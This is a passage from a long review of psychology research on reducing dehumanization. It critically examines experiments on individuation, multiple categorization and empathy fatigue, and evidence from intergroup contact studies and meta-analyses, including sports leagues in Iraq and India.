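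To see what guided these decisions, Lee and colleagues had participants in the second experiment rate how much each sentence resembled them, and analysed the political rounds. Some people give more than others whoever the recipient is, so the researchers set those differences aside and studied the variation that remained, called the *residual variance*. With group sentences this was 216.96, and it dropped to 164.90 once the statistical model included the group label. The label therefore explained

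(216.96 - 164.90) / 216.96 ≈ 24%

of the residual variance, and similarity explained another 1.3%. With personal sentences, the label explained only 1.9% and similarity 8.5%.

The figure of 1.3% is low partly because in-group members always agreed with the participant on the political question shown and out-group members always disagreed, so similarity could hardly vary separately from the label. The fall in the label's share, from 24% to 1.9%, is more informative. Even with personal sentences, about 90% of the residual variance remained unexplained, so similarity was far from determining what people gave.

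A personal sentence might also have created a new group. For example, a participant who reads that the recipient would like to own a dog may think of them both as dog people. Lee and colleagues had separate raters score each of the 336 personal sentences from 0 (suggests a group member) to 100 (suggests an individual). The average was 67.5. The highest-rated sentence, at about 85, came from someone who pulls out their own rotten teeth. If new groups were forming, similarity should have mattered more for the sentences that suggested groups. It did not in the political rounds, and in the arbitrary rounds it mattered more for the sentences that suggested individuals.

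Lee and colleagues call the personal sentences "humanizing", but they measured giving and did not ask participants how much mind they saw in the recipient. If a personal sentence made people more generous by making them think about the recipient's mind, giving to in-group members should have risen or stayed level, but it fell. Similarity fits the results better. In-group members already shared the participant's political view, and a random fact about their childhood could easily make them seem less like the participant.

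Lee, Kranton and colleagues (2021) published an expanded version with four experiments. These also included trust games, in which people hand money to a partner who may return some of it, and altruistic punishment, in which they pay to penalize someone. Personal information again reduced generous or cooperative behaviour toward the in-group. They concluded that group conflict may come less from failing to see out-group members as human than from favouritism attached to labels, which personal information weakens. This is close to the sceptical view of dehumanization.

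Individuation sometimes benefits in-group members. In the first experiment by Koetke and colleagues, 750 mildly flattering words about Alex made people feel warmer toward her and think her more moral when she was from their own side. Those participants rated one person rather than dividing money between groups. *The Human Factor* also points to a benefit. In its moral dilemmas, participants were less likely to sacrifice someone to save others when the researchers had made that person seem more human.

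### Several labels instead of one

*Multiple categorization* means describing a person with several categories, which weakens the effect of any one label. Richard Crisp and Miles Hewstone, who developed the theory, argue that people can track about four categories at once, and that when a description contains more, no single category is an efficient guide, so people start to see individuals. Albarello and Rubini (2012), in *Reducing dehumanization outcomes towards Blacks*, applied the idea to infrahumanization. Participants dehumanized a black person more than a white one when they were told only the person's skin colour. Adding several other categories to the description reduced this, especially when combined with a reminder of shared humanity.

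Albarello, Rubini and Crisp, in *Promoting Beliefs in the Inalienability of Human Rights*, repeated the main comparisons with 83 white Italian students. One group read about "a Black person", and another read about a young Christian man, black and born in Italy to immigrant parents. The longer description raised the average rating for six secondary emotions, such as hope and remorse, from 4.04 to 4.73 on a 7-point scale. Agreement that ten rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights applied to the person described rose from 5.41 to 5.93. The researchers did not report ratings of primary emotions, so the students may have seen the man as more emotional in general. He also shared a country of birth, and often a religion, with the students.

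Prati and colleagues (2016), in *Humanizing Outgroups Through Multiple Categorization*, found that the extra labels work even when they reveal no common ground. They asked 95 psychology students at the University of Bologna about students at Padova, a rival university. Some read only that the students were from Padova. The rest also read five extra labels, which were all shared with the participant, all unshared or a mixture. In the unshared version, the Padova students were under 18, vegetarian and athletic, preferred classical music and supported a different football team. Ratings on uniquely human traits averaged roughly 3.7 on a 7-point scale without the extra labels and between 4.4 and 4.6 with them (d = 1.18), and all three versions worked about equally well.

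Those traits included faults such as "arrogant" and "irresponsible", and ratings of both faults and virtues rose. Ratings of traits that other animals might share did not change significantly. Greater liking would not produce this pattern, so the experiment is better evidence of a specific change in perceived humanness than most research that uses trait lists.

The second experiment used the same method with 113 students and the label "immigrants". With the extra labels, ratings of secondary emotions rose from 3.27 to about 4, while primary emotions did not change significantly. Perceived threat dropped from 4.52 to between 2.95 and 3.51. In a third experiment, 96 students described immigrants in their own words, and the extra labels increased the proportion of words that coders classed as uniquely human. Using their own words avoids leading participants with a list, but it again allows liking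 to affect the results, since common words in the "human" class included "sympathetic" and "broad-minded", and those in the other class included "rude" and "unemotional".

Prati and colleagues argue that extra labels lead people to see others as individuals, who then seem less threatening and therefore more human. Their mediation analyses fit that sequence, but the researchers randomized only the labels.

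There is also a simpler explanation for the results with immigrants. Participants in the one-label condition judged immigrants in general, while the others judged particular kinds of immigrants who don't sound alarming, such as young students in the same town or middle-aged workers with children in the countryside. People can think well of student immigrants without changing their view of immigrants in general. The experiments also had only about 25 students per condition, and the effects of a line of text, at more than one standard deviation, would probably shrink in larger studies.

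A *counter-stereotype* combines two labels that people do not expect to find together, as in "female mechanic". According to the continuum model, such a clash should push people to look beyond the category they first put someone in. Prati and colleagues did not test clashing labels, but their ordinary lists of age, music and food preferences worked without an obvious contradiction. Surprise therefore does not seem necessary, though it might add to the effect.

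### Whether the change spreads to the group

The way individuation helps one person can keep it from helping their group. If Alex benefits because readers stop thinking of her as a conservative, they have no reason to revise their opinion of conservatives. Koetke and colleagues found no effect on attitudes toward the opposing group as a whole, and they cite earlier work in which the benefits often did not extend beyond the individual. People also tend to rate individual members of an out-group more favourably than the group, which suggests that they judge the two separately even without an intervention. The tendency reverses for politicians, perhaps because a politician represents the party.

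The researchers therefore looked for a more limited spread, from Alex to Alex's friends. In the third experiment, participants read the tweets, then saw a diagram of Alex's social network and rated four people in it, knowing only their names and positions in the network. Participants assumed that Lucas, a direct friend, and Emma, who was one step further away, shared Alex's politics, but did not assume this about the two more distant people.

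When Alex was an opponent, personal tweets lowered negative feeling toward Lucas from 4.97 to 4.45 on the 9-point scale, and toward Emma from 4.41 to 4.03. Feeling toward Alex improved by 1.64 points, so the improvement was roughly a third as large for Lucas and a quarter as large for Emma. Participants also became more willing to try to empathize with Lucas. Ratings of his and Emma's morality did not change significantly, and the researchers did not ask how much mind participants saw in either of them.

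Part of this spread may have little to do with political opponents, since a likeable person may make her friends more likeable whatever their politics. When Alex was on the participant's own side, negative feeling was also lower after the personal tweets, at 3.41 instead of 3.72 toward Lucas and 3.77 instead of 3.94 toward Emma. These differences were smaller than when Alex was an opponent, but not significantly so. All the ratings came from the same session, so how long even this limited effect lasts is unknown. Research on contact examines whether repeated good experiences, such as receiving help from several members of a group, spread further.

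### When people would rather not know

*A Process Account of Dehumanization* treats mentalizing as a matter of willingness as well as capacity. Personal details give people something to think about, but some may not want to think about it, because a vivid sense of someone's suffering is tiring and creates pressure to help. Cameron, Harris and Payne (2016), in *The Emotional Cost of Humanity*, tested whether people deny mind to others to avoid that fatigue and pressure.

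In their first experiment, 173 people read about a homeless black man who needed help. Half read that he had lost his home because of drug addiction, and half read that he had lost it because of an illness he couldn't control. The researchers told participants that they would later watch the man's video appeal, and that earlier viewers had found it intense and distressing. Participants who read about the addiction expected helping him to be more exhausting, and attributed less mind to him, than those who read about the illness. Anticipated exhaustion statistically accounted for part of the difference in mind, though the researchers had randomized only the cause of his homelessness, not how exhausting people expected helping him to be.

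The second experiment randomly assigned 405 people to read either that empathizing with the man would be exhausting or that it would be inspiring and rewarding, with half in each group. Only those led to expect exhaustion attributed less mind to the addicted man than to the ill one. This is good evidence that expected emotional strain affects how people judge minds, and the effect doesn't require hostility or a wish to excuse past harm.

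The effect of the promised reward on how people saw the addicted man is less clear. In the University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* (2016), Cameron says that it did not make people more likely to humanize him, and only removed the difference between the two men. But the same article reports that participants saw the homeless man in a more human light whether he was addicted or ill. These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the addicted man's rating did not change, the difference could have disappeared only because the ill man's rating fell, which would not reduce dehumanization.

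The ratings covered traits such as self-control, morality, fear and pain. Some participants may have given the addicted man a low score for self-control because they think addiction weakens it, without doubting that he feels pain. But that belief alone cannot explain the results of the second experiment, because the man had the same addiction in both versions, which differed only in how demanding participants expected empathy to be.

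If expecting exhaustion leads people to see less mind in someone, an appeal full of harrowing personal detail could backfire, especially if it opens with a warning. Describing the same encounter as rewarding might keep more people engaged. Participants in these experiments had agreed to read about the man, whereas a pedestrian who expects the encounter to be exhausting can cross the road before learning anything about him.

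## Does contact lead groups to see each other as more human?

A student in a weekly video seminar with students in Cairo has to listen to them, whereas a pedestrian can walk past a homeless man. She also meets several of them repeatedly over months, so she has more reason to revise her opinion of the whole group than someone who reads about one member. Psychologists have studied intergroup contact for more than sixty years, mostly as a remedy for prejudice. Borinca, Van Assche and colleagues (2023), in *Dehumanization of outgroup members and cross-group interactions*, note that relatively little of this research is about whether contact makes the other group seem more human.

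None of the studies that examined whether contact leads groups to see each other as more human randomly assigned people to actually meet. In the randomized studies, participants only imagined, simulated or read about contact.

### Surveys of people who have met

In *Intergroup Contact Reduces Dehumanization and Meta-Dehumanization* (2021), Bruneau, Hameiri and colleagues pooled 12 surveys from five countries, with 5,388 participants and eight target groups. People who reported better contact with a group showed less blatant dehumanization of it. They were also less inclined to believe that the group saw their own group as less than human (*meta-dehumanization*).

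This result concerns the *quality* of contact, meaning how pleasant, equal or cooperative it was, rather than its *quantity*, meaning how often people meet. People can meet often without enjoying it, as prison guards and prisoners do. Quality may well matter more, but it is harder to measure fairly because a report of quality is partly a judgment of the other group. Someone who thinks Muslims are primitive may remember a dull chat with a Muslim colleague as unpleasant, while a more tolerant person remembers the same chat as nice. Dehumanization could then produce the same correlation by lowering the reported quality of contact, even if better contact did not reduce dehumanization.

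Measuring contact first and dehumanization later helps a little in judging whether contact reduces dehumanization. Bruneau and colleagues surveyed 1,103 Americans twice, six months apart, and the quality of their contact with Muslims in the first survey predicted how much they dehumanized Muslims in the second. The later dehumanization cannot have caused the contact reported earlier. But people who already dehumanized Muslims could have reported bad contact and then continued to dehumanize them, so the result supports an effect of contact only if it holds among people who began with the same level of dehumanization. Even then, a third factor such as a tolerant workplace could improve people's encounters with Muslims and, over the following months, their opinions of them.

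There is less evidence on the quantity of contact than on its quality. *Intergroup Contact and Outgroup Humanization* (Capozza, Di Bernardo and Falvo, 2017) describes a 2007 longitudinal study by Rupert Brown and three co-workers, in which frequent encounters with an out-group predicted less infrahumanization later. It also describes a survey of Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, in which Tania Tam and colleagues multiplied the quality of contact by its quantity and found that people with a higher product infrahumanized the other side less. But the product doesn't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality. On two 7-point scales, someone with many poor encounters (quantity 6 × quality 2) gets the same score as someone with a few excellent ones (quantity 2 × quality 6).

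Indirect contact shows similar correlations. In *Effective Ways for Reducing Dehumanization*, Prati, Crapolicchio and colleagues (2023) review a study in Kosovo of *extended contact*, knowing that someone in one's own group has a relationship with someone in the other. They also review Italian research on seeing or reading about friendly encounters with immigrants in the mass media. People with either kind of contact tended to see the out-group as more human. They describe these findings as effects of contact, which goes too far for extended contact at least. In *Intergroup contact as a strategy to improve humanness attributions*, Capozza and Falvo (2014) concluded that the evidence on extended contact and on friendships between groups was only correlational. A woman whose friends have immigrant friends probably belongs to a circle that thinks well of immigrants, and she may have picked up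 her views from that circle without ever thinking about those friendships.

Most of these studies also come from rich Western democracies. One exception, also correlational, is a study in Cyprus that Gallardo and colleagues cite. It found that Turkish Cypriots who had more positive contact with Greek Cypriots dehumanized them less.

### A semester of online meetings

The best evidence on real contact comes from university programmes that connect American students with Muslim students abroad. Bruneau and colleagues studied 487 American students and found that a semester of this "virtual contact" was associated with less dehumanization of Muslims and less meta-dehumanization. Because the programme organized the contact, the study did not have to rely on participants' memories of it.

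Hebel-Sela, Hameiri and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual contact improves intergroup relations between non-Muslim American and Muslim students*, followed this with two much larger quasi-experiments, with 2,886 participants in total. The programme linked non-Muslim students in the United States with Muslim students from the Middle East, North Africa and Southeast Asia. Such programmes combine text messages with live video. The researchers compared the answers of students who took part with their own earlier answers and with those of a control group. Students who took part came to see more overlap between themselves and the other group, held better attitudes toward it, dehumanized it less and felt less dehumanized by it.

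Measuring the change over time in both the programme and a control group makes the programme's effect easier to isolate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that students in the programme rate the other group 12 points below their own on the ascent scale before the semester and 7 points below afterwards, while the gap in the control group goes from 15 to 14. The gap shrank by 5 points in the programme and by 1 in the control group, so the programme's estimated effect is 5 - 1 = 4 points. The subtraction adjusts for the programme students being more tolerant to begin with, and for anything that affected the programme and control groups equally, such as a news event halfway through the semester.

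It does not account for students whose views were already improving when they signed up, or for those who dropped out after their conversations went badly. After months in a programme meant to build mutual understanding, students also know which answer on the ascent scale would please the organizers.

The large sample does not solve any of these problems, and it also allows small effects to reach statistical significance. If each quasi-experiment had about 1,440 people, split evenly between programme and control group, a d of only about 0.1 would be significant. Attitudes improved along with perceived humanity, so some or all of the change on the humanity measure could reflect greater liking. Three of the four researchers on the 2021 paper also worked on the 2025 one, so no independent team has yet confirmed the result.

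Still, simple self-selection cannot easily explain why students in the programme changed more over the semester than others did. The programme probably helped the students who chose it. It is unclear whether it would help those who would never choose it, who presumably dehumanize most.

### Experiments in which nobody meets

In *imagined contact*, people picture a pleasant meeting with a stranger from the other group. It is cheap and easy to randomize, and researchers can use it where real meetings are rare or people avoid them.

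In *Can Imagined Contact Favor the “Humanization” of the Homeless?*, Falvo, Capozza and colleagues (2015) asked 40 Italian students to close their eyes and imagine meeting a homeless person for the first time. The students were to imagine a positive, comfortable interaction in which they noticed pleasant, interesting and unexpected things about the person. Another 40 students imagined a landscape. Everyone then wrote down what they had imagined and rated homeless people in general on a 7-point scale.

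Average ratings on four uniquely human traits (reasoning, rationality, morality and intellectual ability) were 4.19 after the imagined meeting and 3.66 after the landscape (d = 0.52). Ratings of instinct, drive, impulsiveness and impetus hardly differed, at 4.62 and 4.56. Pilot studies had found the two sets of traits equally pleasant, so general goodwill should have raised both. However, people admire all four uniquely human traits, and the list includes no human vices such as spite.

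A score of 4 on this scale means "neither true nor false", so the imagined meeting took students from mildly doubting that homeless people are rational and moral to having no opinion either way. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 0.98 points, or from almost no change to a large one.

Imagining a landscape is a weak control, because students in that group did not think about homeless people until the questionnaire. The effect could come from the imagined conversation, or from a few minutes of thinking about one particular homeless person, which is individuation. A control group that imagined a homeless person but not a conversation with him would help to separate the two. Unlike readers of the story about Alex, the students in this study rated the whole group, so the change spread beyond the person they imagined.

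Vezzali, Capozza and colleagues (2012), in *Increasing outgroup trust, reducing infrahumanization, and enhancing future contact intentions*, tested a longer version of imagined contact with Italian fourth-graders. Over three weeks, the children imagined meeting an unknown immigrant child in different places, such as at school or in the park. They answered questions a week after the last session, whereas most tests of imagined contact measure people straight away. The exercise raised trust in immigrants, and children who trusted immigrants more attributed more uniquely human emotions to them. This indirect effect does not by itself establish that the exercise raised the emotion ratings overall.

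*Imagined intergroup contact promotes support for human rights through increased humanization* (Prati and Loughnan, 2017) offers the best evidence that imagined contact does more than increase liking. It used Haslam's distinction between uniquely human traits, which separate people from animals, and human nature traits, which separate people from machines. People tend to see Roma as animal-like and Japanese people as machine-like. Participants attributed more uniquely human traits to Roma after imagining contact with them, and more human nature traits to Japanese people after imagining contact with them. In the second of the three studies, better attitudes toward Roma did not explain the change, and participants also became more supportive of human rights.

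Liking a group more would not by itself obviously explain why people change their ratings specifically on the kind of trait they usually deny that group. But the ratings that started lowest also have the most room to rise, which could explain part of the pattern.

People who give kinder answers about a group may not act more kindly toward it. *Testing the Effectiveness of Imagined Contact as a Tool*, a Durham University thesis with eight studies and 1,762 British participants, found that imagined contact increased emotional support for drug addicts but not donations to charity.

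#### Walking a figure toward a face

Capozza and colleagues used an on-screen substitute for contact. In their second experiment, 19 Italian students saw photographs of six Moroccan faces and a small drawn figure that they were to think of as themselves. On 72 trials, they pressed a key to make the figure walk up to a face while they imagined a positive, cooperative interaction. On another 24, they made it walk away from an oval.

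In one control group, 20 students walked the figure toward pictures of furniture and away from ovals, so they saw no Moroccan faces. In the other, 18 students moved the figure right when a Moroccan face appeared and left for an oval, so they saw the faces as often as the contact group did but without approaching them.

Students then rated Moroccans on the same eight traits that Falvo and colleagues used. For the four uniquely human traits, the average was 4.74 in the contact group, 4.06 in the sideways group and 3.64 in the furniture group. The effect of contact was d = 0.91 against the sideways group and d = 1.39 against the furniture group. Merely seeing the faces made no significant difference. Ratings of traits such as instinct did not differ between groups, and the main result held when the researchers adjusted for how favourably students evaluated Moroccans.

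The smaller effect, 0.91, is the better estimate. In a separate sample, 45 students who did no training gave Moroccans an average of 4.02 on the uniquely human traits, almost the same as the sideways group. The furniture group gave lower ratings than both, perhaps by chance, which inflates the effect measured against that group. Even 0.91 is implausibly large for some minutes of pressing keys, and it comes from groups of fewer than 20 people.

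This task is contact only in a loose sense. A real Moroccan could make a joke, disagree, or have a job or opinions the student didn't expect, and she would learn something new. In the on-screen task, everything good about the encounter comes from the student's own imagination, as the instructions require. Capozza and colleagues themselves call the task "a special form of imagined contact". The 2023 review by Prati and colleagues wrongly cites it as experimental evidence that face-to-face interaction reduces dehumanization, even though no one met face to face in the experiment.

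The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of walking. Only the contact group imagined a pleasant interaction, so imagining it could account for the entire result. A fourth group that walked up to the faces without imagining anything would have separated the two effects.

#### News that the other group helped

People also learn about other groups from stories about their own group's dealings with them. *From humanitarian aid to humanization* (Davies, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments using news of aid after a natural disaster. In the first, participants who read that an out-group had helped their own group infrahumanized that out-group less, whether the aid was large or small. Reading that their own group had helped the out-group had no such effect. People learn something about an out-group's intentions when it helps them, but when their own group gives the help,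 they mostly learn that their own group is generous.

In the first experiment, however, the news reduced infrahumanization but not dehumanization. In the second, it did reduce dehumanization, but again only when the out-group had helped the participants' own group.

Media stories can also increase dehumanization. Borinca and colleagues cite research in which portrayals of immigrants as spreaders of infectious disease increased both its subtle and blatant forms. The average effect of "media contact" therefore depends on its content, and the other things people watch can weaken the effect of a programme that shows them friendly encounters.

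### Anxiety, empathy and trust

Researchers who study prejudice usually attribute the benefits of contact to emotions. Meeting people makes the next meeting less frightening and makes it easier to empathize with them and trust them. Several studies have tested whether the same emotions link contact to seeing the other group as more human.

The review by Borinca and colleagues reports that direct and extended contact are linked to seeing the out-group as more human through greater empathy and lower anxiety. *Can intergroup contact improve humanity attributions?* (Capozza, Trifiletti and colleagues, 2012) proposes a longer chain. People with more contact see the boundary between the groups as less important and think of both groups as sharing an identity. This is associated with less anxiety and more empathy, which are associated with seeing the out-group as more human. For extended contact,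 there is also evidence that social norms play a role, since people who know that others in their group have friends in the out-group conclude that such friendships are acceptable. Borinca and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the role of knowledge, although it is a more obvious candidate because people who meet a group learn facts about it.

All of that evidence comes from correlations, which would fit several other orders of events. In the experiment with the walking figure, Capozza and colleagues at least randomized the first step. The average uniquely human rating across the two control groups was 3.84, so contact raised it by 4.74 - 3.84 = 0.90 points. Of this, the mediation analysis attributed 0.18 points to increased trust, or

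0.18 / 0.90 = 20%

of the effect. The task also reduced anxiety, but less anxious students did not credit Moroccans with more human traits. Four fifths of the effect therefore ran through something other than trust, and the experiment does not identify what.

Even the 20% is doubtful, because a reversed model, in which contact made Moroccans seem more human and this in turn made students trust them, also fitted the data. The measures of trust and humanity also overlap. One of the four human traits was morality, and it is hard to trust people without thinking them at least somewhat moral, so students who agreed that "I trust Moroccans" and then rated them as moral may have been giving nearly the same answer twice.

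If trust matters, it would help explain why the aid experiments worked only when the out-group gave the help. To test this properly, researchers would have to vary trust directly, for example by having an out-group member keep or break a promise, and then measure whether participants' view of the out-group's humanity changes.

### Does humanization lead to contact?

People who see a group as more human may be more willing to meet its members. If so, contact and humane views could each lead to the other, and some of the correlation in the surveys would come from people who sought out contact because they already held humane views.

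Capozza and colleagues tested this in the first of their two experiments. On each trial, 61 Italian students saw a Moroccan face or an oval and said whether a row of Xs appeared above or below it. Just before the Xs, the computer flashed a word for 40 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to notice. For 31 students, the words paired with Moroccan faces were human ones, such as "morality", "pride" and "citizen". For the other 30, they were words such as "instinct", "rage" and "cub". The students then moved the small figure toward or away from Moroccan names like Abdul, and the researchers timed how quickly they began. The table gives the average times in milliseconds.

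| Words paired with Moroccan faces | Toward Moroccan names | Away from Moroccan names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human words | 692 | 800 | 108 |
| Animal and non-human words | 708 | 742 | 34 |

The students who had seen human words were clearly quicker to approach than to avoid. Among those who had seen animal words, the difference was smaller and not quite significant. The researchers had also predicted that students would approach faster after human words than after animal words, but the times (692 and 708) did not differ significantly. Students were slower to avoid after human words (800 against 742), but that difference was not significant either.

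No group saw neutral words, so the animal words might have weakened an existing readiness to approach. Capozza and colleagues disagree because the 45 untrained students already associated Moroccans with animal words and with traits such as impulsiveness. In their view, the animal words only repeated what participants believed. That is plausible, but an existing association could still become stronger. Starting a key press a tenth of a second sooner also doesn't show that someone would sit next to a Moroccan person on a bus.

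In the longitudinal study of real-life contact by Brown and his co-workers, more frequent contact predicted less infrahumanization, but lower infrahumanization did not significantly predict more frequent contact. This is modest evidence that contact comes first. Another explanation may be that people have little control over whom they meet, since much of that depends on schools, employers and rents, so a person with humane views has few chances to act on them.

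Randomly assigning people to real meetings would remove the problem, but none of the studies above did this and then measured perceived humanity. Prati and colleagues wrote in their 2023 review that very few studies of ways to reduce dehumanization measure actual behaviour or test anything outside the laboratory. Research on the online programme has since moved into the field, but without random assignment.

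In *Has intergroup contact delivered*, Lowe (2025) estimates that contact reduced prejudice by an average of about a tenth of a standard deviation across 41 preregistered randomized experiments. If contact had an equally weak effect on perceived humanity, it would raise ascent ratings by about two points, based on the spread in Americans' ratings of Arabs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, whereas Falvo and colleagues had 40.

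## How strong is the causal evidence for contact, and how could it work?

Researchers have run dozens of randomized trials of real meetings between groups, but these mostly measure prejudice, trust or behaviour, not how human the other group seems, so they are only indirect evidence about dehumanization. A man may come to like his Muslim teammates without changing his idea of what goes on in their minds. But people who dehumanize a group usually dislike it too, so if contact hardly changes dislike, a large effect on dehumanization would be surprising.

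### The average effect

Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, pooled 209 outcomes from 61 papers with more than 30,000 participants. Every experiment randomly assigned who had in-person contact with members of a real out-group, whether as roommates, classmates, soldiers or teammates, or in a single conversation. Contact improved outcomes by an average of 0.292 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.214 to 0.371). In a trust game with ten tokens, that is about one extra token given to the partner. Only 8 of the 209 outcomes were significantly negative.

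This average is probably too high. The less precise studies found larger effects, as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Suspiciously many results were also only just statistically significant, which suggests that some researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result. Correcting for missing studies lowered the average to 0.237, and a deliberately conservative correction for selective analysis lowered it to 0.17.

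The average effect in preregistered studies was 0.152. That figure deserves more weight than the corrected ones because preregistration makes selective reporting harder, while the corrections rely on assumptions about how much selective reporting occurred. But the preregistered studies are also newer, and effects have declined over the years, so bias may not account for the whole difference.

Lowe's estimate is lower still. Across the 41 preregistered experiments he reviewed, with 39,623 participants, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations for contact alone and 0.13 for programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training. An effect of 0.08 would, for example, raise the share of people who agree to hire an out-group member from 50% to 54%.

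| | Clochard | Lowe |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 61 papers, registered or not | 41 experiments, all preregistered |
| Starting point of the search | Papers | Registered plans |
| Contact | In person only | 34 in person, 7 online |
| Outcomes counted | All main outcomes in the paper | Primary outcomes named in the plan |
| Contact alone and combined programmes | Pooled | Separate |
| Average effect | 0.292 (0.152 if registered) | 0.08 alone, 0.13 combined |

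Lowe searched three registries for experiment plans filed by the end of 2023, found 53 suitable experiments and obtained results for 41, published or not. Starting from the plans made him less likely to miss failed experiments. His choice of outcomes and comparisons also lowered the estimate. For 13 experiments that were also in an earlier version of Clochard's analysis, Lowe's method gave an average of 0.04, compared with Clochard's 0.12.

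The online experiments had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than the others, so including them does not explain his lower average. Six of the seven brought together political opponents, mostly by text message. The effects may be larger because people find chatting online less frightening than meeting a stranger in person, or because participants in online studies can more easily guess which answers the researchers hope for.

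A contact programme should thus produce a small benefit on average, probably between 0.08 and 0.15 standard deviations, but results vary a lot from place to place. Lowe estimates that a new programme's true effect would fall between about -0.2 and 0.35 standard deviations in 95% of cases, and that roughly three in four programmes would do some good.

### Allport's conditions

The theory behind these trials goes back to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice under the right conditions. His student Thomas Pettigrew later summarized these conditions in what became the standard list of four. The groups should have equal status in the situation, share a goal and cooperate to reach it, and authorities, law or custom should support the contact. Allport also wanted contact to lead to "the perception of common interests and common humanity". Researchers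 usually leave this requirement off the list, although it is the most relevant to dehumanization.

In 2006 Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies, most of them without random assignment. They found that people with more contact were less prejudiced even where the conditions were missing, though the conditions seemed to help.

Most papers state that their experiment met Allport's conditions but give little further detail. Clochard therefore showed online participants descriptions of the 61 experiments and had them rate how well each experiment met each condition, from 0 to 100. A second group guessed the average score and could win money for accurate guesses, which was meant to discourage careless answers. The average score for each condition was between 60 and 69, and no experiment scored above 90 on any condition.

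These scores predicted little about the size of the effects. Experiments with more pleasant encounters had somewhat larger effects, but equal status and the potential for friendship made no significant difference. Clochard's introduction links stronger support from authorities to larger effects, but the detailed results report no such link. Contrary to expectation, experiments that scored ten points higher on common goals had effects about 0.07 standard deviations smaller.

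That last result does not justify giving groups opposing goals. Clochard compared experiments that also differed in many other ways, and tested many characteristics on only 209 outcomes. Scores for common goals ranged only from 43 to 86, so they provide little evidence about contact between groups that share almost no goals. The five best predictors together explained less than 30% of the variation in effects.

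A better test is to vary one condition at random within an experiment, and Lowe describes several such trials. In his own cricket leagues in India, playing on the same team as men of other castes improved relations, while playing against them had negative effects, though the estimates were imprecise. This supports the idea that contact works better when people share goals. The evidence on cooperation is more mixed. Lowe paid some teams for their joint performance and others for individual performance. Individual pay gave teammates a reason to compete, but contact worked about equally well under both schemes.

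In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindus to all-Hindu teams or to teams with Muslims. On assembly lines, where workers had to coordinate constantly, mixing reduced productivity but tended to improve Hindus' attitudes. In jobs that needed little coordination, mixing did neither. Whether workers needed each other seems to have mattered more for Hindus' attitudes than how smoothly they worked together.

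To test whether equal status matters, Kenneth Greene and colleagues had Mexicans spend ten minutes on a task with a supporter of a rival party. They told some participants that both partners' answers would count equally toward the reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only when the partners had equal status. Lowe describes no trial that varied support from authorities.

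Contact can meet all four conditions and still have little effect. Among the in-person experiments in Lowe's review that met them and lasted at least four hours, the average effect was only about 0.05. Norwegian recruits who shared a room with ethnic minority soldiers for eight weeks came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but did not become more likely to believe that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, researchers randomized classroom seating for more than 2,000 pupils. They detected no effect on ethnic discrimination or friendships after the pupils had spent several hundred hours at neighbouring desks.

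### Football in Iraq and cricket in India

Two field experiments show where the benefits of contact tend to stop. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) worked with Christian amateur footballers whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many Christians in the area believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit in the Islamic State's attacks.

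Mousa recruited 42 Christian teams for two-month leagues and told the players that each team would get three extra members, who might not be Christian. She ranked the teams by how much their players thought they had in common with Sunni Arabs, paired teams with similar rankings, and randomly chose one team in each pair to receive three Muslims. The other received three more Christians. The Muslim newcomers were about as skilled as the Christian ones and had also fled the Islamic State, which probably made a good experience more likely.

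At the end of the season in Mousa's study, the Christian players voted for a newcomer from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, and those from mixed teams were 26 percentage points more likely to choose a Muslim. They were also 13 points more willing to join a mixed team the next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week.

The training result is the most striking but the hardest to interpret, because a mixed team that stayed together would count as training with Muslims. Mousa points out that 15% of the mixed teams later recruited Muslims from elsewhere, but habit might explain the result for the rest. The prize vote is better evidence because players couldn't vote for a teammate.

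Mousa found that playing on a mixed team had no detectable effect on behaviour away from the pitch, which she measured in three ways. She invited all players and their families to a mixed dinner with traditional dancing, gave each player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, a 40-minute drive away, and let players donate their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organization or to a neutral one that helped both communities. Players from mixed teams also did not become detectably more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less likely to blame Muslim civilians for Christians' suffering. They did agree more that dividing Iraqis by ethnicity and religion is arbitrary, but that belief is abstract and holding it may require little of anyone.

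Driving to Mosul takes more time, fuel and nerve than marking a ballot, which may explain part of the contrast. Mousa also had so few teams that she could have missed small effects. But when she compared the two sets of behaviours directly, the effect on the pitch was larger by about 30 percentage points or more. In an exploratory analysis, players on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant of Muslim strangers, so the effects of contact may extend to strangers when the experience is unusually good.

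Lowe found a similar pattern in cricket leagues, where he randomly assigned men to teams from their own caste group or to mixed teams. Men whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50% more other-caste players for a future match. They also traded with and befriended other-caste men who had not been on their team, though these effects were weaker and stayed within the village's social network.

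Lowe found that contact had a smaller effect on outcomes about the out-group in general than on outcomes that included the people participants had met. The difference was 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations across the experiments that measured both, of which there were at most a dozen. Clochard found a smaller difference, and a clearly positive average effect on views of the whole out-group.

A good experience with a teammate might not improve a player's view of the teammate's group, for two reasons. The player may treat the teammate as an exception, which psychologists call *subtyping*, or he may reason correctly that one friendly man is weak evidence about millions of others. Psychologists disagree about the remedy. Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued for playing down group labels during contact, so that people get used to seeing individuals. Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown argued for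 keeping the labels visible, so that people connect the good experience with the group. The finding that personal details about a political opponent improved views of her but not of her party supports Hewstone and Brown's argument.

Meeting more people may also help. Lowe and three co-workers had Hindus work with either the same Muslim for six days or a different Muslim each day. Working with the same person created stronger social and economic ties, but only the Hindus who worked with several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed behaviour toward Muslims in general.

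### Learning from unexpected help

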